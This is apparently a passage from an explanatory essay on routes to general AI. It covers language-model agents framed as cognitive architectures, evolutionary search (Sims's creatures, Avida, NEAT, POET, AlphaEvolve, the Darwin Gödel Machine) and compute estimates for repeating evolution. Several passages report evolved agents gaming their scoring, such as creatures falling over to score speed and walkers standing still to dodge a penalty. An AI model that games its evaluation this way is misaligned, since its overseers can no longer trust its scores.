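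*NL2GenSym* (2025) has language models write Soar rules from ordinary descriptions, and demonstrates this on a water jug problem. If this became reliable, it would remove much of the labour of writing rules by hand. A model that can write correct rules for a puzzle could presumably solve the puzzle without them, but the rules would still be useful because people can read and check them, and they take very little compute to run. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) tests whether language models can translate existing ACT-R and Soar models.

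### Are language-model agents cognitive architectures?

Most developers now put memory, tools and a planning loop around a language model, rather than adding a language model to a cognitive architecture. Sumers and colleagues proposed a common description of such agents, CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), based on Soar and similar systems.

"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" compares language models to production systems. A production rule can replace one string of symbols with another. A language model extends a text X with a continuation Y, so it behaves like a huge set of rules X → XY, each with a probability. Programs around the model control which of these rules apply. For example, an agent that looks things up turns a question Q into Q plus a document, and then into Q plus the document plus an answer. An agent that criticises itself answers the question,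 criticises that answer, and then writes a better one.

CoALA divides an agent into memory, actions and a decision loop. Actions are either internal, such as reasoning, recalling or storing something, or external, such as running a program or moving a robot. A coding agent fixing a bug might recall notes about the project, reason about the cause, edit a file, run the tests and save what it learned. The table compares such agents with Soar.

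| Function | Soar | Typical language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A network of symbols | The text that the model receives |
| Knowledge of how to act | Written or learned rules | The model's weights, plus instructions and code |
| Facts and experiences | Two separate memories | Searchable notes, files or databases |
| Choosing an action | Preferences and a fixed procedure | The model chooses, sometimes after comparing options |
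| Getting stuck | An automatic substate | Depends on the program, often another prompt |
| Keeping a solution | Chunking writes a rule | The agent may save notes or code |

By Laird's description, these agents are cognitive architectures, because their memory and control loop stay the same while the tasks change, but they are more loosely specified than the older ones. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA has no formal chunking mechanism and no activation equations. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for giving facts and experiences different names but the same rules for updating them. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of one conversation should usually fade. ACT-R's activation equation would work well for the conversation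 but poorly for the fact, which doesn't become less true when nobody has used it for a month.

Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with eight general software frameworks for agents and 42 more specialised systems. They found that modern agents had adopted or independently arrived at much of the older work on memory, planning, skills and recovery from errors. Several combinations were still missing, such as Soar's full response to being stuck, in which the agent identifies the kind of impasse, works on it in a separate space and compiles the answer into a rule. Fan and Lan propose experiments to test whether restoring such combinations helps, but do not claim that it will. Their scores for individual systems are provisional because a second person had not yet checked them.

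Researchers have measured large gains from simpler structures. In 2023 Shunyu Yao, a co-author of CoALA, and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on 100 hard games in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. The model solved 4% when it wrote out one line of reasoning per game. They then added a program that had it suggest several next steps, judge each one and continue from the most promising, and it solved 74%. Part of the gain came from making more attempts, since the model solved 49% when it made 100 ordinary attempts at each game and any success counted.

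This search closely resembles what Soar does in a substate when several operators tie. But nobody had to write rules for proposing and judging the steps, because the model could already do the arithmetic needed for both. Developers have since trained language models to explore alternatives within their own reasoning, so an outside program probably adds less on such puzzles now.

A language model with no memory or planning loop can still answer questions on almost any subject, whereas a Soar agent with no rules does nothing. In systems that combine a language model with an architecture, most of the general ability therefore comes from training the model, which *OpenCog Hyperon* did not predict. A good architecture can make that ability more reliable and apply it to longer tasks.

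The outer structure seems to matter most for learning after training. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so anything an agent learns from its work has to be stored outside them. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the building game Minecraft, saved each working program it wrote and reused it later. It collected 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier agents, and its progress levelled off when the researchers removed the library of saved programs. Like chunking, saving programs lets an agent reuse a solution without working it out again, but it does not change the underlying model. The agent therefore gets better at writing new programs only where an old one helps.

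## What has evolutionary search produced?

Evolutionary search has produced simulated swimming creatures, logic programs and neural networks that play video games, but nothing close to the range of things people can learn. People choose only how candidate designs can vary and how to score them, whereas the designers of a cognitive architecture choose its memories and control loop. Repeated variation and selection then find the design. The best argument for this approach is that natural evolution produced human intelligence without a designer.

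### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually random ones, and repeats three steps:

1. **Scoring.** Test every candidate and give it a score, called its fitness.
2. **Selection.** Keep the candidates with the best scores and discard the rest.
3. **Variation.** Refill the population with altered copies of the survivors (mutation) or mixtures of two survivors (crossover).

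Suppose the task is to find a neuron that computes "A and B". The neuron multiplies each input, 0 or 1, by a weight and fires if the sum is at least 1. A candidate is a pair of weights, and its score is the number of right answers on the four possible input pairs.

| Generation | Weights for A and B | Mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 and 0.3 | Fires for A alone | 3 |
| 1 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Silent when both are on | 3 |
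| 1 | 1.5 and 1.1 | Fires for A alone and for B alone | 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 and 1.3 | Fires for B alone, silent when both are on | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.3 | None | 4 |
| 2 | 0.2 and 1.1 | Fires for B alone | 3 |

The algorithm keeps the two candidates that scored 3 and makes one altered copy of each. Lowering the weight of 1.2 by 0.4 happens to give a neuron that is always right. Unlike gradient descent, this method needs only a score, so it can also change things that don't vary smoothly, such as the number of legs on a robot. But the score has to be well chosen. The neuron with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 survives the first round even though it never fires.

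### Evolved creatures and evolved programs

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose bodies and control systems changed together. Each creature consisted of blocks connected by joints, with sensors and a network of simple functions that turned their readings into forces. Its genetic description was a set of growth instructions, so one mutation could change every copy of a leg. A population usually had 300 creatures. A program simulated each one for perhaps ten seconds and scored it, for example by swimming speed. It then kept the best fifth and replaced the others with offspring of the survivors.

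After 50 to 100 generations, some creatures paddled with flippers, some wound through the water like snakes, and some hopped on land. Sims had not designed any of these movements. Some creatures also exploited flaws in the scoring. A tall creature could reach a high speed on land by falling over, so Sims let each one settle on the ground before measuring its speed. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also includes outtakes of creatures cheating in other unexpected ways. Each run selected for a single behaviour, and a snake-like swimmer had to evolve further before it could crawl on land.

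Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how a complicated ability can evolve. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself, with occasional errors, but could not perform any logic function. Programs that evolved any of nine logic functions got extra processor time and so copied themselves faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 0s and 1s and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, and EQU takes at least five NANDs. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times faster.

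| What earned extra processor time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations that earned nothing for simpler functions failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that could earn all nine rewards.

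The team traced one successful population in detail. The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, but replacing any of 35 of its 60 instructions destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. The previous mutation had disabled the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation, so a search that rejected every harmful change would have missed this solution.

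Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. That is a good answer about biology, but it points to the main difficulty for AGI, because a person or process would have to reward the abilities that lead to general intelligence, and nobody has a list of them.

### NEAT: evolving the wiring of a network

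Neuroevolution applies evolutionary search to neural networks. Traditional systems fixed a network's wiring and evolved only its weights. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves both. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. Mutations then adjust weights, add connections or add neurons. To add a neuron, NEAT splits an existing connection in two. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it keeps the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

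Crossover is difficult because two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order. If one has its hidden neurons in the order A, B, C and the other has them in the order C, B, A, a child may get C, B, C and lose whatever A did. NEAT avoids this by giving each new connection a permanent number when it first appears, so the program can match connections that have the same origin.

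New wiring also tends to lower a network's score until its weights have adapted, so ordinary selection would remove it too early. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, using the distance

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E is the number of connections in one network that are numbered above the other network's highest, and D is the number of other connections that only one network has. W is the average difference between the weights they share, N adjusts for size, and the c's set the importance of each term. Suppose one network has connections 1 to 5 and 8, and another has 1 to 7, 9 and 10. Then E is 2 (connections 9 and 10) and D is 3 (connections 6, 7 and 8). With c₁ = c₂ = 1, c₃ = 0.4, N = 1 and W = 0.5, the distance is 5.2. The usual threshold was 3, so these networks belong to different species.

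A species gets offspring in proportion to its average score, whatever its size. In a population of 150, an old species with an average of 50 and a new one with an average of 40 would get about 83 and 67 offspring, even if the new species had only ten members before. This gives the new wiring time to improve.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on the task of balancing two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. In the harder version, the network received no speed information and had to infer it from earlier positions.

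| Method | Networks tested before success, on average |
|---|---|
| Cellular Encoding, which also evolves wiring | 840,000 |
| Enforced Subpopulations, with fixed wiring | 169,466 |
| NEAT | 33,184 |

On the easier version, NEAT and Enforced Subpopulations did about equally well. Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT to see which mattered. It failed in 25% of runs without dividing the population into species, and in 80% with fixed wiring. This is good evidence that evolution can find useful wiring on its own, but the networks were tiny, with at most four hidden units in those that solved the easier version.

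### Evolution strategies on Atari games

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simpler method to much larger networks with fixed wiring. The program makes many copies of one network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, and lets every copy play. It then moves the original weights θ towards the noise that led to high scores:

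θ ← θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

Here ε is the noise given to a copy, F is that copy's score, n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise and α is the step size. For a network with a single weight and σ = 0.1, if noise of +1 leads to a score of 12 and noise of −1 to a score of 8, the sum is 12 − 8 = 4. Dividing by nσ, which is 0.2, gives 20, an estimate of the slope of the score, so the weight should go up. The method is therefore close to gradient descent, except that it finds the gradient by trial instead of by backpropagation.

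Computers can run the copies separately and need to share only their scores, which makes the method fast. Using 720 processors, Salimans and colleagues trained a network on each of 51 Atari games in about an hour. The networks scored higher than A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method that had trained for a day, on 23 games and lower on 28. Training used about three times as many frames of play as A3C but roughly the same computation, because it skipped backpropagation. With 1,440 processor cores, the method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. It also found unusual gaits, such as walking sideways, that the comparison method in that test never produced.

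These results show that evolution-like methods can train networks of a useful size. They are weaker evidence that evolution is a distinct route to AGI, because the program improved one network at a time by following an estimated slope. It also scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, because random changes to the network that don't affect the score give no direction for improvement.

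### Why artificial evolution stalls

Searches often stop improving because every small change to the best candidate makes it worse, even though much better designs exist further away. Rewarding progress towards a goal can cause this. For example, a robot in a maze that is rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it if the route out first leads away from it. The steps towards a good solution often do not resemble the solution, as with the harmful mutation in Avida.

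Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley responded by developing novelty search, which drops the goal. It keeps an archive of past behaviours and selects the individuals that behave most differently from them. A robot that ends up somewhere new in the maze is selected to reproduce, whether or not it is nearer the exit. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) report in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the method worked on deceptive mazes and two-legged walking. Later methods, known as quality-diversity algorithms, also look for good performance but keep the best candidate of each of many types. One evolved pictures that an image-recognition network would recognise as particular objects. The successful lineages often passed through seemingly unrelated kinds of object first.

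However varied its solutions are, a population stops improving once it has mastered a fixed problem, such as a maze. Competition helps, because each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that this happened in Avida. But Wang and colleagues argue that competition at a fixed task, such as Go, would never produce a machine that writes poetry or invents mathematics, so the environment has to evolve as well.

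### POET and AI-generating algorithms

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex things. Novelty alone is a poor definition, since a stream of random numbers is always new. Edward Hughes and colleagues therefore added in 2024 that an observer must be able to learn from what the process produces.

POET tries to create such a process by evolving problems along with their solutions. It starts with flat ground and a network that controls a simulated two-legged walker, then repeats three steps:

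1. Alter the existing courses by changing their gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness. Keep a new course only if its walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and favour the most unusual ones.
2. Improve the walker on each course with the method that Salimans and colleagues used.
3. Try walkers on each other's courses, and replace a walker if another does better there.

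Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while solving a course requires at least 230. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle and stand still, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. A control method that made courses gradually harder, moving directly towards a chosen difficult course, also failed to match POET on many of the chosen courses. This suggests that the detours through other courses were necessary.

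POET could invent only within clear limits, however. Five types of parameter, such as gap width and stump height, defined every possible course, and each had a maximum. Everything POET discovered was a way of walking over obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

Jeff Clune, a co-author of the POET paper, proposed a much larger version of the idea in *AI-GAs* (2019). He contrasts the "manual" approach, in which people try to build general AI themselves, with an AI-generating algorithm that learns how to produce it. Such an algorithm would have to find network architectures and learning methods and generate suitable environments. Clune thinks either approach could produce general AI first. NEAT finds architectures and POET generates environments, both on a small scale, but no one has combined all three parts at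 a scale that would test the proposal. The fact that natural evolution produced general intelligence makes the proposal plausible in principle, but doesn't show that people have the resources to carry it out.

### Letting language models propose the changes

Most random mutations are harmful or make no difference, as in Avida. Researchers have therefore begun to ask language models trained on a great deal of human-written code to suggest the changes instead.

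Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to evolve programs. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The language model modifies some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system keeps its programs varied with methods from evolutionary computing, such as evolving several groups separately and keeping good programs of different lengths or complexity.

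AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. AlphaEvolve has also improved data-centre scheduling and circuit design, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies it to a wide range of mathematical problems. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

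Evolutionary search still requires much human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months refining their problem specifications, because hidden constraints became apparent only as results arrived. Evolutionary search also needs an evaluator that can score every candidate. Matrix calculations are easy to score, but nobody has an evaluator for general intelligence.

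The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to the AI system itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The search began with one coding agent, a language model that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied the records of its test results, proposed an improvement and rewrote its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

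After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent had developed finer tools for viewing and editing files. It also made several attempts at a problem and had a language model pick the best. The table shows its results on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Agent and test | Before evolution | After evolution |
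|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Evolved and tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then given a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The tests on the other benchmark are the most convincing, because they rule out the possibility that the agent had merely adapted to the tests used for selection. The improvement also carried over to a language model that the search had not used. Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score, so the archive preserved lower-scoring agents that led to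 better ones, as novelty search's archive is meant to do.

Work published in 2026 changes how these systems choose and improve agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. So an agent that scores 30% but has descendants that reach 50% would be a better parent than one that scores 40% and whose descendants do no better. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. People fixed the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and maintaining its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a newer system, Hyperagents, that can also edit its procedure for making modifications, and reports gains in several domains.

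### What the language model contributes

Zhang and colleagues kept the language model frozen, so their search changed only the tools and instructions around it, the kind of outer structure that CoALA describes. Before the first round, the model could already read a bug report, understand a program and think of a sensible improvement, because it had been trained by gradient descent on text and code that people had written. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of the underlying model also limit their system. AlphaEvolve also gets its ability to write code from language models trained this way.

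This makes both systems poor evidence for evolution as an independent route to AGI. They show that selection and a varied archive can get more out of a trained model. If a future version could retrain its own model, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, evolution might contribute directly to general ability. For now, the evidence that doesn't depend on a trained model comes from experiments like Avida, NEAT and POET. These show that variation and selection can produce designs that no one planned, but in each case people had first built a small environment in which the next useful step was within reach.

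## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

The searches in Avida, NEAT and POET were tiny compared with the natural evolution that produced humans. A computer that could match that search might produce general intelligence without anyone understanding how it works. The best-known estimate of the computation required is about 10^41 FLOP, roughly 100 trillion times as much as the largest known AI training run.

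### The evolutionary argument

Since the 1970s Hans Moravec, a roboticist, has treated human evolution as a reason for confidence in AI. Moravec compares it to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before engineers managed it. Chalmers, whose argument for emulation came up earlier, gives the reasoning in this form:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
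2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two reasons for believing it. One is that a problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it, so engineers will find some solution of their own. This requires a confidence in engineers that evolution doesn't justify. The other reason is that engineers could run an evolutionary algorithm on computers fast enough to repeat the search. Both reasons assume that the evolution of intelligence was not a fluke.

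### Counting the neurons

To estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution, Shulman and Bostrom leave out most of the history of life. Computers run on electricity, for instance, so the search doesn't need to evolve a cell's energy supply again. The two count only the period since nervous systems appeared, which they round up to a billion years, and only the neurons a program would have to simulate to evaluate each animal's fitness.

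Insects account for most of the total number of neurons. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they have 10^24. Allowing ten times as many for all animals gives 10^25. Humans add little, since before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

A very simple neuron model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life, which takes

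10^25 neurons × 1,000 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s

Simulating one neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s, and compartment models take 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Models that describe groups of neurons together could need as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, although their own inputs put the low end at about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, so another century of progress at that rate would have reached only about 10^31 FLOP/s.

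### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computation this might take with six biological quantities, and the largest of these was the computation in all animal brains since neurons appeared. Most of our ancestors were tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, the worm's phylum, as the typical animal:

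10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The 10^4 FLOP/s is roughly one operation per second for each of the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. The 10^16 seconds is about 600 million years, rounded.

Shulman and Bostrom's 10^37 FLOP/s is a rate, so comparing it with Cotra's total means multiplying it by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. This gives about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times Cotra's figure. The table shows how much each input can change the answer.

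| Input | Low value | High value | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of evolution | 600 million years | 1 billion years | Less than 2-fold |
| Neurons alive at any time | 3 × 10^23, in Cotra's nematodes | 10^25, from Shulman and Bostrom | About 30-fold |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 | 10^10 | 10 billion-fold |

The choice of neuron model affects the estimate far more than the facts about animals do. That choice depends on how much biological detail intelligence needs, and people who want to emulate brains disagree about this.

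Our World in Data's highest estimate of the computation used to train any AI model is about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At Cotra's rate, animal brains would have done that much in 94 seconds. The true record may be higher, because many of the newest leading models have no published estimate. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace the record would reach 10^41 in about 22 years. Such growth probably can't last that long, because a single training run can't outgrow the world's supply of AI chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity of those chips has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

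### Why the figure may be too high

Natural selection does not favour intelligence in particular. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and into removing the same lethal mutations again and again. An engineer could instead test candidates directly on reasoning, using gradually harder problems. Cotra adds that animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and that survival is a noisy measure of ability.

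Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and see no good way to choose between them. These savings would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. El Capitan could do 10^16 FLOP in less than a hundredth of a second, so a saving of 25 factors of ten is not credible for Cotra's total, but smaller savings still span a huge range.

The figure is therefore more useful as an upper bound than as a forecast. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the whole approach on these grounds. Cotra gave about a 90% probability that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods.

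### Why it may be too low

Cotra counted only the computation inside brains, but animals evolved in a world that a computer would also have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, compares several estimates of the computation this would add. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft throughout the evolutionary period would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a model of the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10^29, both negligible next to Cotra's 10^41.

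But these figures include only one copy of the world. If each of the 10^21 nematodes needed its own copy of Minecraft, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as simulating the brains. Animals can share a world, so the amount needed lies somewhere in between and depends on how much detail their senses and bodies need. Tracking every atom would take far more, 10^60 FLOP by one blogger's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt object that this estimate allows too little computation per atom, but also that it includes many atoms that had no bearing on intelligence.

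Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely. A world of abstract problems could select for reasoning with far less computation. This is plausible, but the designers' choice of problems would limit the search, as it did in POET.

Ege Erdil tried to estimate the computation from energy instead of simulation. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At that minimum, the Earth's energy is enough to erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil roughly reduced this to account for the inefficiency of real systems, the share of energy that had nothing to do with evolution and the Earth's temperature, and got 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the energy efficiency of a human brain or body and got 6 ×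 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP respectively, close to Cotra's figure. This agreement only mildly supports that figure, because it is unclear which of the Earth's processes should count as computing.

### Was human evolution a lucky accident?

All of these figures assume that a second run of evolution would also produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, engineers would have to simulate vast numbers of Earths. Because of an observation selection effect, we cannot tell from our own existence whether intelligence is easy or almost impossible to evolve: anyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it happened.

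Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom examine the two main rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some relevant kind. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

In one thought experiment, a fair coin toss determines how many people are created. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up in room 7. Under SSA, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Under SIA, tails was 100 times as likely as heads before the person saw the room number, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number cancels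 that advantage, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the odds of easy evolution by up to 10^1000. Evolving intelligence can't be too easy, though, because it took 4.5 billion years on Earth and we have seen no aliens. SIA's weakness is that it almost settles the question before anyone looks at the evidence. It also requires anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it.

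Under SSA, our existence is uninformative, but other facts can still be evidence. Whatever led to humans had to happen on Earth, or we would not be here to observe it, but we could have existed without echolocation evolving. If echolocation arises on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by 100.

Intelligent animals outside our line of descent provide the same kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Complex learning therefore evolved several times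 from simple beginnings, so this part of the evolution of intelligence is unlikely to have taken extraordinary luck.

This evidence doesn't cover the earliest or latest steps in the evolution of human intelligence. The common ancestor already had neurons, which may have been unlikely to evolve. No other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, though people may have prevented that by taking over the niche. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't be extended to human abilities, as a chess program can't be extended to conversation.

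### What the timing of evolution shows

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of humans' appearance on Earth to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, observers should usually appear early. Humans appeared late, so the typical time is probably much longer than a planet stays habitable, and Earth was lucky.

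The same date also limits how much luck was involved. A step counts as hard here if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. Among the few burglars who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time, even if one would normally take a hundred hours and another a million years. The time left at the end is also about that long.

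Earth probably has about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so intelligence took about 80% of the available time to evolve. If n hard steps had to happen in order, then among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears this early is 0.8^n. That is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for 20. With hundreds of hard steps, it would be practically impossible for intelligence to evolve as early as it did on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step probably occurred in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

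The method can miss one kind of luck. Perhaps the first nervous system to evolve on a planet usually can't develop into a human-level brain, yet still crowds out better designs. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but the timing on those few would look normal.

Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that correcting for luck would multiply the evolution anchor by at most a million, to 10^47 FLOP. Erdil also argues that no correction is needed if every ability that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. That condition seems too strong, since crows and octopuses show that much of the groundwork for general intelligence is older. Luck in the origin of life or of neurons matters less for AGI, because engineers don't have to wait for either to evolve.

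### What progress since 2020 implies

Cotra's other five anchors all require less computation than evolution. One is the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this figure because machines learn less efficiently than children. Three assume a neural network somewhat larger than a brain and differ in how long it must act before its success can be judged. The last gives that network only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes. All the figures assume the methods of 2020.

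| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's probability | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 11 |
| Network judged over seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 11,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 million |
| Network judged over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 30 million |
| Network judged over months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 110 billion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 110 trillion |

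Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to requirements above the evolution anchor. She combined these figures with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms to get a median date of 2052.

AI has since advanced faster than that forecast suggested. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within two months a new model was estimated to have reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure, from newer and harder tasks, was 27 hours, which exceeds Cotra's guess.

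Programming and mathematics therefore needed at least 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. Better algorithms account for some of the gap, as Cotra expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for discarding the biological anchors because he thought progress depends on new kinds of algorithm that nobody can extrapolate from biology. The evidence since 2020 suggests that Cotra gave too much weight to the anchors that required the most computation. It only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because the transformer, already in use in 2020, has scaled very well.

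Recent forecasters mostly rely on evidence other than evolution. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the computation needed to automate programming from the length of tasks that models can complete and how much models speed up engineers. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

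Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that anyone optimistic enough about AI engineers would not need the evolutionary argument. The last few years have made that optimism easier to justify. But the computation used to train language models doesn't include what evolution used to produce the people who wrote the training text. Cotra's evolution anchor was meant for the ability to learn a complex new skill from little experience over months or years, which models may not get from text. If training on human records fails to produce that ability, engineers may have to search for it, and evolution's computation would again be a relevant upper bound on the computation they need.

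## Would a brain-derived intelligence be safer than a trained one?

The goals of an AGI built by copying a brain or repeating evolution would matter as much as its abilities. Developers shape a trained network's behaviour with examples and rewards, but they can't easily tell which goals it has learned. A faithful copy of a person would start with that person's goals, but a machine that used only the cortex's way of learning, or one that evolved in a simulated world, would not.

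### Copying a person

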